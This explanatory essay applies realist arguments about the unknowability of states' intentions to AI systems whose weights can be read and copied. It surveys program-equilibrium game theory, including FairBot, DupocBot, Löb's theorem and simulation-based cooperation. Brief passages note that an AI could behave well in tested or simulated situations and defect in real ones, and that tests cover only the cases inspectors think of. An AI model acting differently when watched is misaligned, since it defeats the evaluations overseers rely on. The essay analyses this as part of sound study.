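# Inspectable code and the realist premise that others' intentions cannot be known

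## What do realists say cannot be known about other actors?

Realism is a family of theories of international politics in which states compete for power and security, sometimes to the point of war, and treaties and good will restrain them less than one might hope. Much of modern realism rests on the claim that no state can be sure what another means to do with its weapons, now or in twenty years. Governments deliberate in private, have reasons to lie, and change over time.

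An AI system consists of computer files, and whoever holds them can copy them, run them as often as they like and examine every number in them, which nobody can do to a government. If AI systems came to act for states or for themselves, and other AI systems or people could read them, the realists' claim about knowledge might fail for such actors, and some of the competition that follows from it might disappear. How much would disappear depends on what realists claim, and their claims differ.

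### Anarchy and the five assumptions

Realists begin from anarchy, by which they mean that no authority above the actors can protect them or enforce their agreements. An Oxford University Press study guide points out that this is different from chaos, and a world under anarchy can be orderly for long stretches. But a householder who hears a burglar can call the police, while a state that sees tanks at its border has no equivalent authority to call. The Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer calls this the 911 problem, after the American emergency number.

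Classical realists of the mid-twentieth century traced conflict largely to human nature and its appetite for power. Structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz founded with *Theory of International Politics* in 1979, attributes competition for security more to anarchy and the distribution of power than to the character of the actors. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz credits the classical realist Hans Morgenthau with partly recognizing this. When people compete for scarce goods and no one can arbitrate, a struggle for power follows simply because they want those goods, even if none of them is wicked.

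Mearsheimer's own version, known as offensive realism, has five assumptions:

1. Great powers are the main actors, and they live under anarchy.
2. Every great power has some offensive military capability, so each could hurt the others.
3. No state can ever be certain about another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the first goal of every state, where survival means keeping its territory and running its own domestic affairs.
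5. States are rational. They understand their surroundings, think about how others will respond to them, and look to the long term as well as the short.

Mearsheimer derives competition from these assumptions combined, none of which involves a wish to conquer anyone. A state that wants to survive has neighbours that could attack it, cannot be sure that none of them will, and knows that no one would come to its rescue. Its best protection is to be very powerful, because others will hesitate to attack the strongest state. Its neighbours reason the same way. Each state makes the others less safe when it gathers power to feel safe, so even states that only wanted to be left alone end up in an arms race.

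### Mearsheimer against Waltz

Waltz built his theory on only two assumptions, that the system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. Mearsheimer (2006), in *Conversations in International Relations*, a published interview, argues that these two cannot produce competition without uncertainty about intentions. If survival is all that any state wants, no state has a reason to attack, and so no state has a reason to fear attack. He borrows an illustration from another realist, Randall Schweller, that people who had never experienced crime would have no use for the idea of security. Mearsheimer's theory doesn't require an actual aggressor, only that no state can rule out the possibility of one, now or later.

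Waltz is not without an answer. Scarcity is one resource he has: two states that both need the same river have a quarrel however well they understand each other. Folly is another. As Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, recounts, Waltz declined to assume that states are rational. In Waltz's picture sensible states would cause little trouble, since conquest seldom pays and a state that grows too strong provokes the others to combine against it. Many states are not sensible, though. Domestic interest groups or leaders with bad ideas push them into ventures that the system afterwards punishes, and over time the states that follow successful practices tend to rise while others fall by the wayside. Mearsheimer tells all this as a critic, and he draws from it the conclusion that Waltz's theory cannot explain what particular states do. (Waltz was content with that. He wanted to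 explain recurring outcomes, such as the way coalitions form against a dominant power, and left individual decisions to a separate theory of foreign policy.)

This disagreement affects what an observer would have to learn about another actor to stop fearing it. If Mearsheimer is right, knowing its intentions would be enough. On Waltz's view, a state with harmless aims could still blunder into war, so the observer would also want to know how well the state reasons from its aims to its actions, which an inspection that revealed only its goals would not show.

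Mearsheimer told an interviewer that critics would deal his theory a "mortal blow" if they could show that states are able to communicate their intentions to each other. He said he would welcome this, since the world would be more peaceful. But he added that knowing each other's intentions would remove states' fear only if all of them were content with the status quo, because they would still have reason to fear a known aggressor.

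### Rosato's case for pessimism

Mearsheimer mostly asserts this assumption, and Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame has done the most to argue for it. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) disputes the view, held by many scholars, that great powers can reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions. Rosato condensed the argument in a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), and expanded it into a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), where he calls his position intentions pessimism.

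In this debate, an actor's intentions are what it means to do with its capabilities. Rosato means plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term, so intentions are narrower than goals. For example, a state whose goal is security may plan to get it through diplomacy or by destroying its rivals before they grow stronger.

Realists argue first that foreign governments cannot get first-hand information about a state's intentions, meaning direct access to its aims and deliberations. Only a few people know a state's plans for using force. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to disclose them even in an open democracy like the United States, and can lie if pressed.

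The remaining information is second-hand and consists of a state's declarations, interests, domestic character and conduct. There is plenty of it, but Rosato argues that almost all of it fits a peaceful state and an aggressive one equally well. He examines each type in turn.

Governments can easily declare their intentions, and both aggressive and peaceful ones have reason to misrepresent them. A government that plans an attack wants to seem harmless so that its victims relax, while a peaceful one may want to seem dangerous to deter attackers. Every great power knows this about the others, so they give little weight to a statement of good will, even when it is true.

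A state's interests and goals are not much help in working out its intentions either. Historians with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination in Europe, so contemporaries could hardly have known. Even knowing a state's goal would not reveal its plans, because a state that seeks security may still choose war.

Liberal scholars prefer to judge a state's intentions by its domestic character, and they expect democracies, or states with a common ideology, to trust one another. Rosato replies that leaders of democracies can use their privileged information and their authority over defence to get around a peace-loving public, and that states have often fought others that shared their ideology. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States, all of them liberal powers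 by his count. The example depends on counting the Kaiser's Germany as liberal, which many historians would not do.

Realists also argue that a state's conduct is an unreliable guide to its intentions. A state might reveal peaceful intent by cutting its forces, but deep cuts would leave it exposed and could look like weakness, so great powers rarely make them. It might buy only defensive weapons, but delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree which weapons those were, and a great power with several missions needs a mixture anyway. It might join institutions that forbid aggression, but powerful states can break the rules they helped to write. That point is enough for Rosato's argument, though he overstates his case by writing that bodies such as the United Nations have not required explicit renunciations of force. The UN Charter does tell its members to refrain from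 the threat or use of force. A record of past restraint is a good guide only while the same leaders pursue the same goals in the same circumstances.

In the book's chapter *Against Optimism*, Rosato rejects the optimists' arguments that many weak clues add up to strong evidence and that present intentions are decent evidence of future ones. He thinks future intentions are much harder to know, because new leaders take office, existing ones change their minds, and shifts in power or technology give everyone reason to revise their plans.

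Rosato also tests the theory on periods when great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. In all of them he finds that leaders remained acutely unsure of the other side and went on competing. Where one side did stop, he attributes it to a lack of means. He argues that Britain gave up its rivalry with the United States because it had nearer enemies and lacked the resources to compete with them all. Irfan (2023), in a review of *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, admires the book but finds this explanation awkward, particularly for the Soviet Union. A state that can no longer sustain competition may no longer be a great power, in which case its behavior is weak evidence of how great powers behave. Irfan's more basic worry is that intentions belong to individual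 minds, while Rosato attributes them to states. It is unclear how the separate plans of a dozen ministers and generals combine into a single intention that a foreign observer could know or fail to know.

### What the critics answer

Four scholars took up the argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, an exchange in *International Security* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen had each built a body of work on the view that great powers can discern intentions, and Rosato wrote a rejoinder to them.

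Andrew Kydd answers that states can learn about each other's intentions from costly signals. A costly signal is a move that a peaceful state is willing to make and an aggressor is not, or at least would much rather not make. If the move would hurt an aggressor enough, the aggressor won't imitate it, so observers learn something from it that words could not have conveyed. Kydd's leading case is Mikhail Gorbachev. He argues that Western leaders came to trust Gorbachev when he withdrew from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which a leader planning to exploit the West would have been unlikely to do. Mearsheimer argues that the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed, whatever Gorbachev intended. The history alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the signal and the collapse came together.

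Rosato's remark about arms cuts raises a real difficulty for Kydd. A signal must demand enough sacrifice that an aggressor would not send it, yet leave the sender safe if the other side takes the concession and attacks. Sometimes no move satisfies both requirements. When Kydd's signalling game was played in the laboratory, signalling eased the problem without removing it, and low initial trust still kept many players who meant each other no harm from cooperating.

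In *Fear Factor* (2024), Charles Glaser separates greedy states, which want more than security, from insecure ones, which arm because they are afraid. The standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it with superior strength, but doing this to an insecure state risks making it more afraid, and so more heavily armed. Realists call this the security dilemma. Glaser has long argued that states can give evidence of their motives through the forces they choose to build. Mearsheimer grants that this would work in theory if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, but he denies that they can in practice.

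Haas and Owen look at states' domestic characteristics. Haas argues that leaders judge how threatening a foreign power is by how far its ideology is from their own, and Owen argues that liberal states recognise one another as liberal and expect restraint. Rosato's examples of wars between states with similar ideologies count against any simple rule, but they count less against the claim that ideology shifts the odds. A good part of the dispute comes from this difference, because Rosato asks whether a clue could justify confidence, while his opponents often need to show only that it justifies changing an estimate.

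Mearsheimer writes that states must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions. Shiping Tang, another theorist of international security, observed in 2008 that this is a sixth premise, which does not follow from the other five. A state can be unsure whether a neighbour is hostile without treating it as hostile. When people are unsure, they ordinarily estimate how likely the bad case is and how bad it would be, and act accordingly.

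Mearsheimer himself weighs costs and benefits despite uncertainty when the case is concrete. An interviewer argued that, by Mearsheimer's own principles, the United States was right to invade Iraq in 2003, since nobody could be certain where Iraqi weapons might end up in fifteen years. Mearsheimer agreed about the uncertainty but rejected the conclusion, saying he had compared the costs and benefits and found containment far better than war.

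Critics who come to realism from economics go further, arguing that something can be uncertain without being unknowable. Entrepreneurs are never certain what customers will want next year, but many forecast well enough to make a living. Canadians cannot be certain that the United States will not invade, but they do not arrange their lives around the possibility. (This example is somewhat weaker since Donald Trump began to speak of Canada as a fifty-first state, a change that supports Rosato's point about the future.) The critics also find a contradiction in the theory. A rational state, by Mearsheimer's definition, takes account of other states' preferences, which it cannot do if they are unknowable. If they are knowable, a peaceful state ought to be able to make its own known.

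This goes too far as a proof of inconsistency, because Mearsheimer describes rational states as making educated guesses from imperfect information, and one can guess at preferences without knowing them. But if the theory allows for better and worse guesses, it no longer treats preferences as simply unknowable, and the question becomes how good a guess has to be. The economists' remaining objection is that slight doubt leads to relentless competition only if states value security without limit. Real governments give up some security for schools and pensions, and each further tank is worth less to them than the one before.

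### The security game

A small example shows how the quantities are related. An actor that wants only safety must choose between arming and restraint without knowing whether the other side is an aggressor. Its payoffs are as follows.

| | The other side restrains | The other side arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The actor restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The actor arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for the actor, since weapons cost money and it has no use for conquest. The worst is being unarmed when the other actor is armed. For now, we assume that an aggressor always arms and any other actor stays unarmed.

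Let *p* be the probability that the other side is an aggressor. Restraint yields 4 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, an average of 4 − 4*p*. Arming yields an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint does better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, which is when *p* is below 1/3. An actor that puts the chance of aggression at one in four should therefore not arm, even though it is far from certain of the other side's intentions.

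The payoff for restraint against an armed opponent could be −20 instead of 0, for example if defeat meant occupation. Restraint would then be worth 4 − 24*p*, while arming would still be worth 3 − *p*. The threshold would drop to 1/23, a little over 4 per cent, so an actor that is 95 per cent sure of the other's good will should arm.

In general, let *g* be what restraint gains against a harmless opponent (here 4 − 3 = 1) and *L* what it loses against an aggressor (2 in the mild version, 22 in the severe one). Restraint is the better choice when *p*, the probability of meeting an aggressor, is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). This threshold falls as *L* grows, but it reaches zero only if *L* is infinite. With *g* = 1 and a one in a thousand chance of meeting an aggressor, restraint is better as long as *L* is below 999.

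The realist premise has two forms. In the strict form, states can never be certain of others' intentions. This is surely true, but concluding that states should therefore arm also requires Tang's sixth premise, or the limitless value on survival that the economists object to. In the other form, states can seldom push their estimate below the threshold that their situation sets. Rosato's evidence best supports this second form, which is hard to dismiss when national survival is at stake and the threshold is therefore low.

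The game also shows how strong reassuring evidence must be. Suppose the actor starts with even odds that the other side is an aggressor. To bring *p* below 1/3, a reassuring act must be more than twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from an aggressor, and to bring it below 1/23, more than 22 times as likely. A troop withdrawal might well meet the first threshold but not the second, so Kydd and Rosato could agree about what Gorbachev's withdrawals proved and still disagree about whether the West should have disarmed. Several weak clues can also add up to strong evidence. Five independent clues that each favour peace by two to one together favour it by 32 to one. But if a single deceiver staged all five, they are barely stronger evidence than one alone, and Rosato expects governments to stage such clues.

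The assumption that peaceful actors restrain themselves makes restraint look better than it is, because a peaceful actor on the other side faces the same doubts and may arm out of fear. With the mild payoffs, a 20 per cent chance of an aggressor is comfortably under the threshold. But if a fifth of the peaceful actors arm anyway, the chance of facing weapons rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent, and restraint is no longer the better choice. An actor therefore has reason to care about what the other side believes about *it*, as well as what the other side wants.

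### What an AI system consists of

Rosato starts from the premise that the information that would settle what an actor intends is in a few people's heads, where outsiders cannot get at it. Current AI systems have no obvious equivalent to this barrier, at least for someone who has the files.

The largest part of such a system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text or other data goes in as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies some simple fixed functions and passes the output to the next layer. In a language model, the final output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A few hundred lines of source code are enough to define the network of a language model, and a programmer can read them in an afternoon.

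One can learn very little from those lines about how the system will behave, because its behavior depends on the weights, the stored numbers by which the network multiplies. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody writes them. They begin as random values, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the network's outputs come closer to whatever the trainers reward. The same source code with different weights produces a different system.

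What a running system does also depends on its input and, if it has one, its memory. The input includes the instructions and documents it has been given and the results its tools return. Copies with identical weights will bargain in opposite directions if one is told to represent the buyer and the other the seller. Memory consists of notes or records that the system stores during one task and retrieves in another. Predicting how a particular system will act requires knowing all of this, as well as the settings that control how the program chooses among likely outputs.

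A reader who has the whole system, though, has a kind of access that no intelligence service has ever had to a foreign government. The weights are part of the machinery that produces the system's conduct, rather than a statement the system makes about itself or a clue left by its past conduct. The reader can also copy the system and test the copy in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as one where the other side's defences are down and no one appears to be watching. If the copy attacks, the reader has learned something that no diplomat could have learned from a cabinet. Weights therefore look much like the first-hand information that Rosato says states can't obtain.

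The resemblance holds for access but weakens for understanding. In a conventional program, an inspector can find the line containing a rule such as "refuse the loan if income is under 20,000." In a network, the equivalent rule, if there is one, is spread across a great many weights, each of which also takes part in other computations. No label marks the weights that bear on aggression, and a reader who looks up their values still cannot tell what the system would do with an army. Interpretability researchers therefore try to infer what a network represents or computes from its weights and internal activity. There may also be no single stored item that could be called an intention, much as Irfan doubted that a state has one beyond the plans of its officials.

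Running copies of a system avoids part of this problem, because observers can see what it does without understanding why. But they can see this only in the situations they think to test. A model that distinguishes 50,000 text fragments has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of a thousand fragments each, and an aggressor needs to arm on only a few of them.

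## What changes when two programs can read each other?

Game theorists have studied a far easier case than neural networks. The programs are short, each receives the other's complete code before it acts, and nobody doubts that the code is genuine. The results show roughly the most that two competitors could gain from reading each other's code.

The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the left player's payoff.

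| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **The player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who both reason this way get 0 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder problem than the security game, where an actor that was certain of the other's restraint would restrain itself too. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who is certain that the other will cooperate defects to get the 3. Knowing the other's move in advance does not lead to cooperation if that move does not depend on one's own.

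### Programs that play for their owners

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. J. V. Howard later compared them to two good students working out the same sum. Just as the students will get the same answer, the players will either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. The argument is controversial, partly because it assumes that the two players will reason alike.

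If the players are programs, they can check each other's intentions by reading each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to the 1980s, when the economist Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game begins. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. But Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in a 1998 book, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave it the general form that later work has used.

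In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Say that player 1 submits *p*₁ and player 2 submits *p*₂. The first program runs with the second as its input and outputs an action, *p*₁(*p*₂), and the second does the same with the first. If *u*₁ gives player 1's payoff for any pair of actions, then player 1's payoff from the two programs is

*U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)),

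and player 2's is defined in the same way. A pair (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) is a program equilibrium if *U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂\*) for every program *p*₁ that player 1 could have submitted, and likewise for player 2. In other words, neither player gains by replacing its own program while the other's stays the same.

Two CliqueBots pass this test, so each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else, even a program that would have cooperated, faces a CliqueBot that defects, and gets 0 or −1. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator is still 3, but no program can get it against CliqueBot, because a program that defects against CliqueBot is not a copy of it.

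Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, after an older result about repeated games that was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it for games with any number of players: a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, where players may randomise but must do so independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the amount to which the others could hold it down if they tried. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amount is 0, since a player who always defects never gets less. (The theorem also restricts which programs players may submit, to exclude those that would run forever.)

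The theorem covers unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. Both do better than 0, so programs that can read each other can enforce this arrangement by defecting whenever the other's code differs from the agreed text. Player 1 cannot get a better deal by changing only its own program.

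CliqueBot is also brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a trivial change breaks it, such as adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs would still do the same things in every other respect, but their code would no longer match, so each would defect. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. Programmers could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but then they would have to decide in advance whom to trust, and the program's ability to read its partner's code would add little.

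### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Vladimir Slepnev devised FairBot in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues later published it.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement such as "this program outputs 'cooperate' when given that input" becomes a statement about numbers, which the axioms may be strong enough to prove. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds an easy proof. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof to find.

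No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, and if the axioms prove only true statements, the other program does cooperate. This protection does not depend on any estimate of the opponent's character.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is much less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first, and so on without end. Most people conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. The searches in fact succeed because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system proves that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system also proves the statement itself.

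Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so A and B are both true.
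4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing except the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic can reproduce them. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B" outright. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) sketches in words why the theorem holds here. The sketch uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, the two programs cooperate". (Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.) Suppose that Ψ is provable. The system can then also prove that Ψ is provable, since it can check the proof. From this and Ψ, it can prove that the two programs cooperate, and on finding this proof they do cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate. This conclusion is equivalent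 to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection looks just as consistent at first. They do so because FairBot acts on finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, while nothing in its code responds to a proof of defection. The argument relies only on the two programs' rules, not their text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, which CliqueBots could not do.

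FairBot can't be run in this form, because its search through all possible proofs never ends when there is no proof to find. Critch's version, which later authors call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), stops after checking every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if it has found none. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to limited searches, because a proof might exist but be too long to find. Critch therefore proved a version for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for even the simplest proof, they defect.

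Critch's result also covers programs that differ in more than wording. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within the program's limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The limit includes an allowance, G, that grows with the length of the opponent's code, because longer programs take longer to reason about. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and the allowance grows fast enough.

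Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium. A player who replaces their DupocBot can get a payoff of at most 2, by submitting another program that provably cooperates. If the replacement defects, the remaining DupocBot defects too.

Searching every string of characters in alphabetical order for a proof would take impossibly long, because the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs started with the proof that DupocBots cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. For more complex programs, the main obstacle may be finding any proof at all.

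### Surprising pairings

Critch writes that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question about two FairBots, and that all of them, like him, gave the wrong answer at first. Critch and colleagues later put the same question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted defection.

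CupodBot also behaves counterintuitively. It reverses DupocBot's default, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot and can never defect against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

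Critch and colleagues could not settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since settled it for a particular formal system, with a computer-checked proof. Their system treats the two actions as interchangeable labels, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the labels swapped, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, CupodBot must cooperate and DupocBot must defect.

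The following table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent, with a large and equal limit on proofs.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four. Critch and colleagues use such results to advise human institutions. They suggest that before an organisation opens its inner workings to others, it should switch from cooperating unless it expects defection to defecting unless it expects cooperation. Otherwise, two organisations that had got along because neither understood the other might become able to predict a breakdown, and so cause it. They recognise that this advice rests on an analogy. Ministries do not search for formal proofs,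 and an institution that announced it would defect by default might alarm others before they had read its rules.

Even specialists can misjudge these programs, although the code is only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues set an exercise about DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They ask what it does against CooperateBot, mark the question as easy, and give mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues report that this answer is wrong. Since CooperateBot never defects, the statement can be true only if DIMCID does not cooperate. DIMCID is therefore in effect looking for a proof of its own defection, and finding one would make it defect. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so it defects against an opponent that could not harm it.

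### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs simply do this, they never finish, because each keeps starting a new run of the other. Caspar Oesterheld found a way to avoid this loop in 2019. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without running the opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

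When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.1, the chain has ten levels on average and about a one in 200 chance of running past 50. It ends eventually with probability one. The last copy cooperates, the copy above imitates it, and so on up to the two programs actually playing.

A rival program might try to take advantage of the free cooperation. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q* when it faces the ε-grounded FairBot. The simulated rival receives the same input as the real one and cannot tell that it is in a simulation, so it too cooperates with probability *q*. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since a player gains 3 when the other side cooperates and pays 1 when it cooperates itself, the rival's average payoff is

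3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, the rival's expected payoff rises with *q*, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets only 0.3. At ε = 2/3 the rival gets 2 whatever it does, and above 2/3 defecting gives it more. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3, the range Oesterheld (2022) gives in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

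Oesterheld also shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, although the first relies on simulation and the second on proof. DupocBot can prove that the FairBot will cooperate if DupocBot does, because the FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. By Löb's theorem, DupocBot can then prove that the FairBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. This compatibility matters if the programs have different authors who have not agreed on a method. CliqueBot cooperates with neither program.

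Simulation has a practical advantage for AI systems. As Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but anyone who has the network can run it. But the calculation above assumes that the simulated program can't distinguish the simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

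Simulation becomes harder with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so after ten levels over 350 simulations are in progress, and the number grows with each level. A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but it might blame the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 must punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, the simulated player 2 may have been responding to a defection in its own simulation of player 3, and player 1 cannot tell which of them defected first.

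Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets the number of levels of simulation, and each program simulates all the others with fewer levels remaining, so the process has to stop. The levels then work like the rounds of a repeated game, in which every program sees what all of them did earlier and can identify whoever defected first. With this shared randomness, simulation can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others could hold it down to.

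Without shared randomness, the full folk theorem does not hold for programs that rely on simulation. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to share. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, so two pirates can punish a third, but only by acting together. When their random numbers are independent, one sometimes detects the defection and hires a lawyer when the other does not. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time can then average more than 10.6, so the equal split is not stable. Cooper and colleagues do prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from every player's action.

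### Defection is still an equilibrium

All these programs allow cooperation, but none guarantees it. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can do better by switching, because DefectBot defects no matter what code it reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game, produced by programs that ignore their input. Two rivals in an arms race might therefore keep arming even if they could read each other perfectly, because each would correctly see that the other will arm.

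Which equilibrium players would reach is partly an empirical question. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and calculated their equilibria with the payoffs used here. The equilibria involved either full cooperation or full defection, except for one mixed case in which both sides cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated large populations in which programs met at random and those that earned more than average became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. DupocBot was essential to this, since it was the only program that appeared in all the fully cooperative equilibria.

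This result is encouraging, though a realist could fairly object that great powers are a poor match for such a population. There are few of them, they do not meet at random, and one that loses badly may not survive to the next round. The result also depends on which programs are available at the start.

### A visible rule in place of known aims

Something like DupocBot would help a great deal in the security game, where *p* is the probability that the other side is an aggressor. Suppose an actor restrains itself only if it can prove that the other side will too, and every peaceful opponent uses a compatible program. The actor gets 4 against peaceful opponents and 2 against aggressors, an average of 4 − 2*p*. Always arming would get it at most 3 − *p*. The conditional rule is better whenever *p* is below 1, so the actor no longer needs to be fairly sure that the other side is peaceful before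 restraining itself. A worse payoff for being caught unarmed would not change this, because the actor is never unarmed against an armed opponent.

Reading the other side's code removes only part of the uncertainty about intentions on which Mearsheimer and Rosato build. Each side knows what the other's program will do, but not what the other side wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would still rather have 3 than 2. A purely selfish player would submit DupocBot because no program gets a higher payoff against another DupocBot, and a player who sincerely wished the other well would submit the same code.

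Good will that anyone can read may even be a disadvantage. Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, when it could defect and get 3. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it. But it exploits CooperateBot by defecting, because CooperateBot's code plainly shows that it is unconditionally peaceful.

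A program's code reveals a rule that its player has to follow, because the player cannot intervene after submitting it. For this reason, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models in games of this kind, describes program equilibrium as a way of making credible commitments. In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors used much the same mathematics to represent commitments between human institutions, such as contracts and promises about prices.

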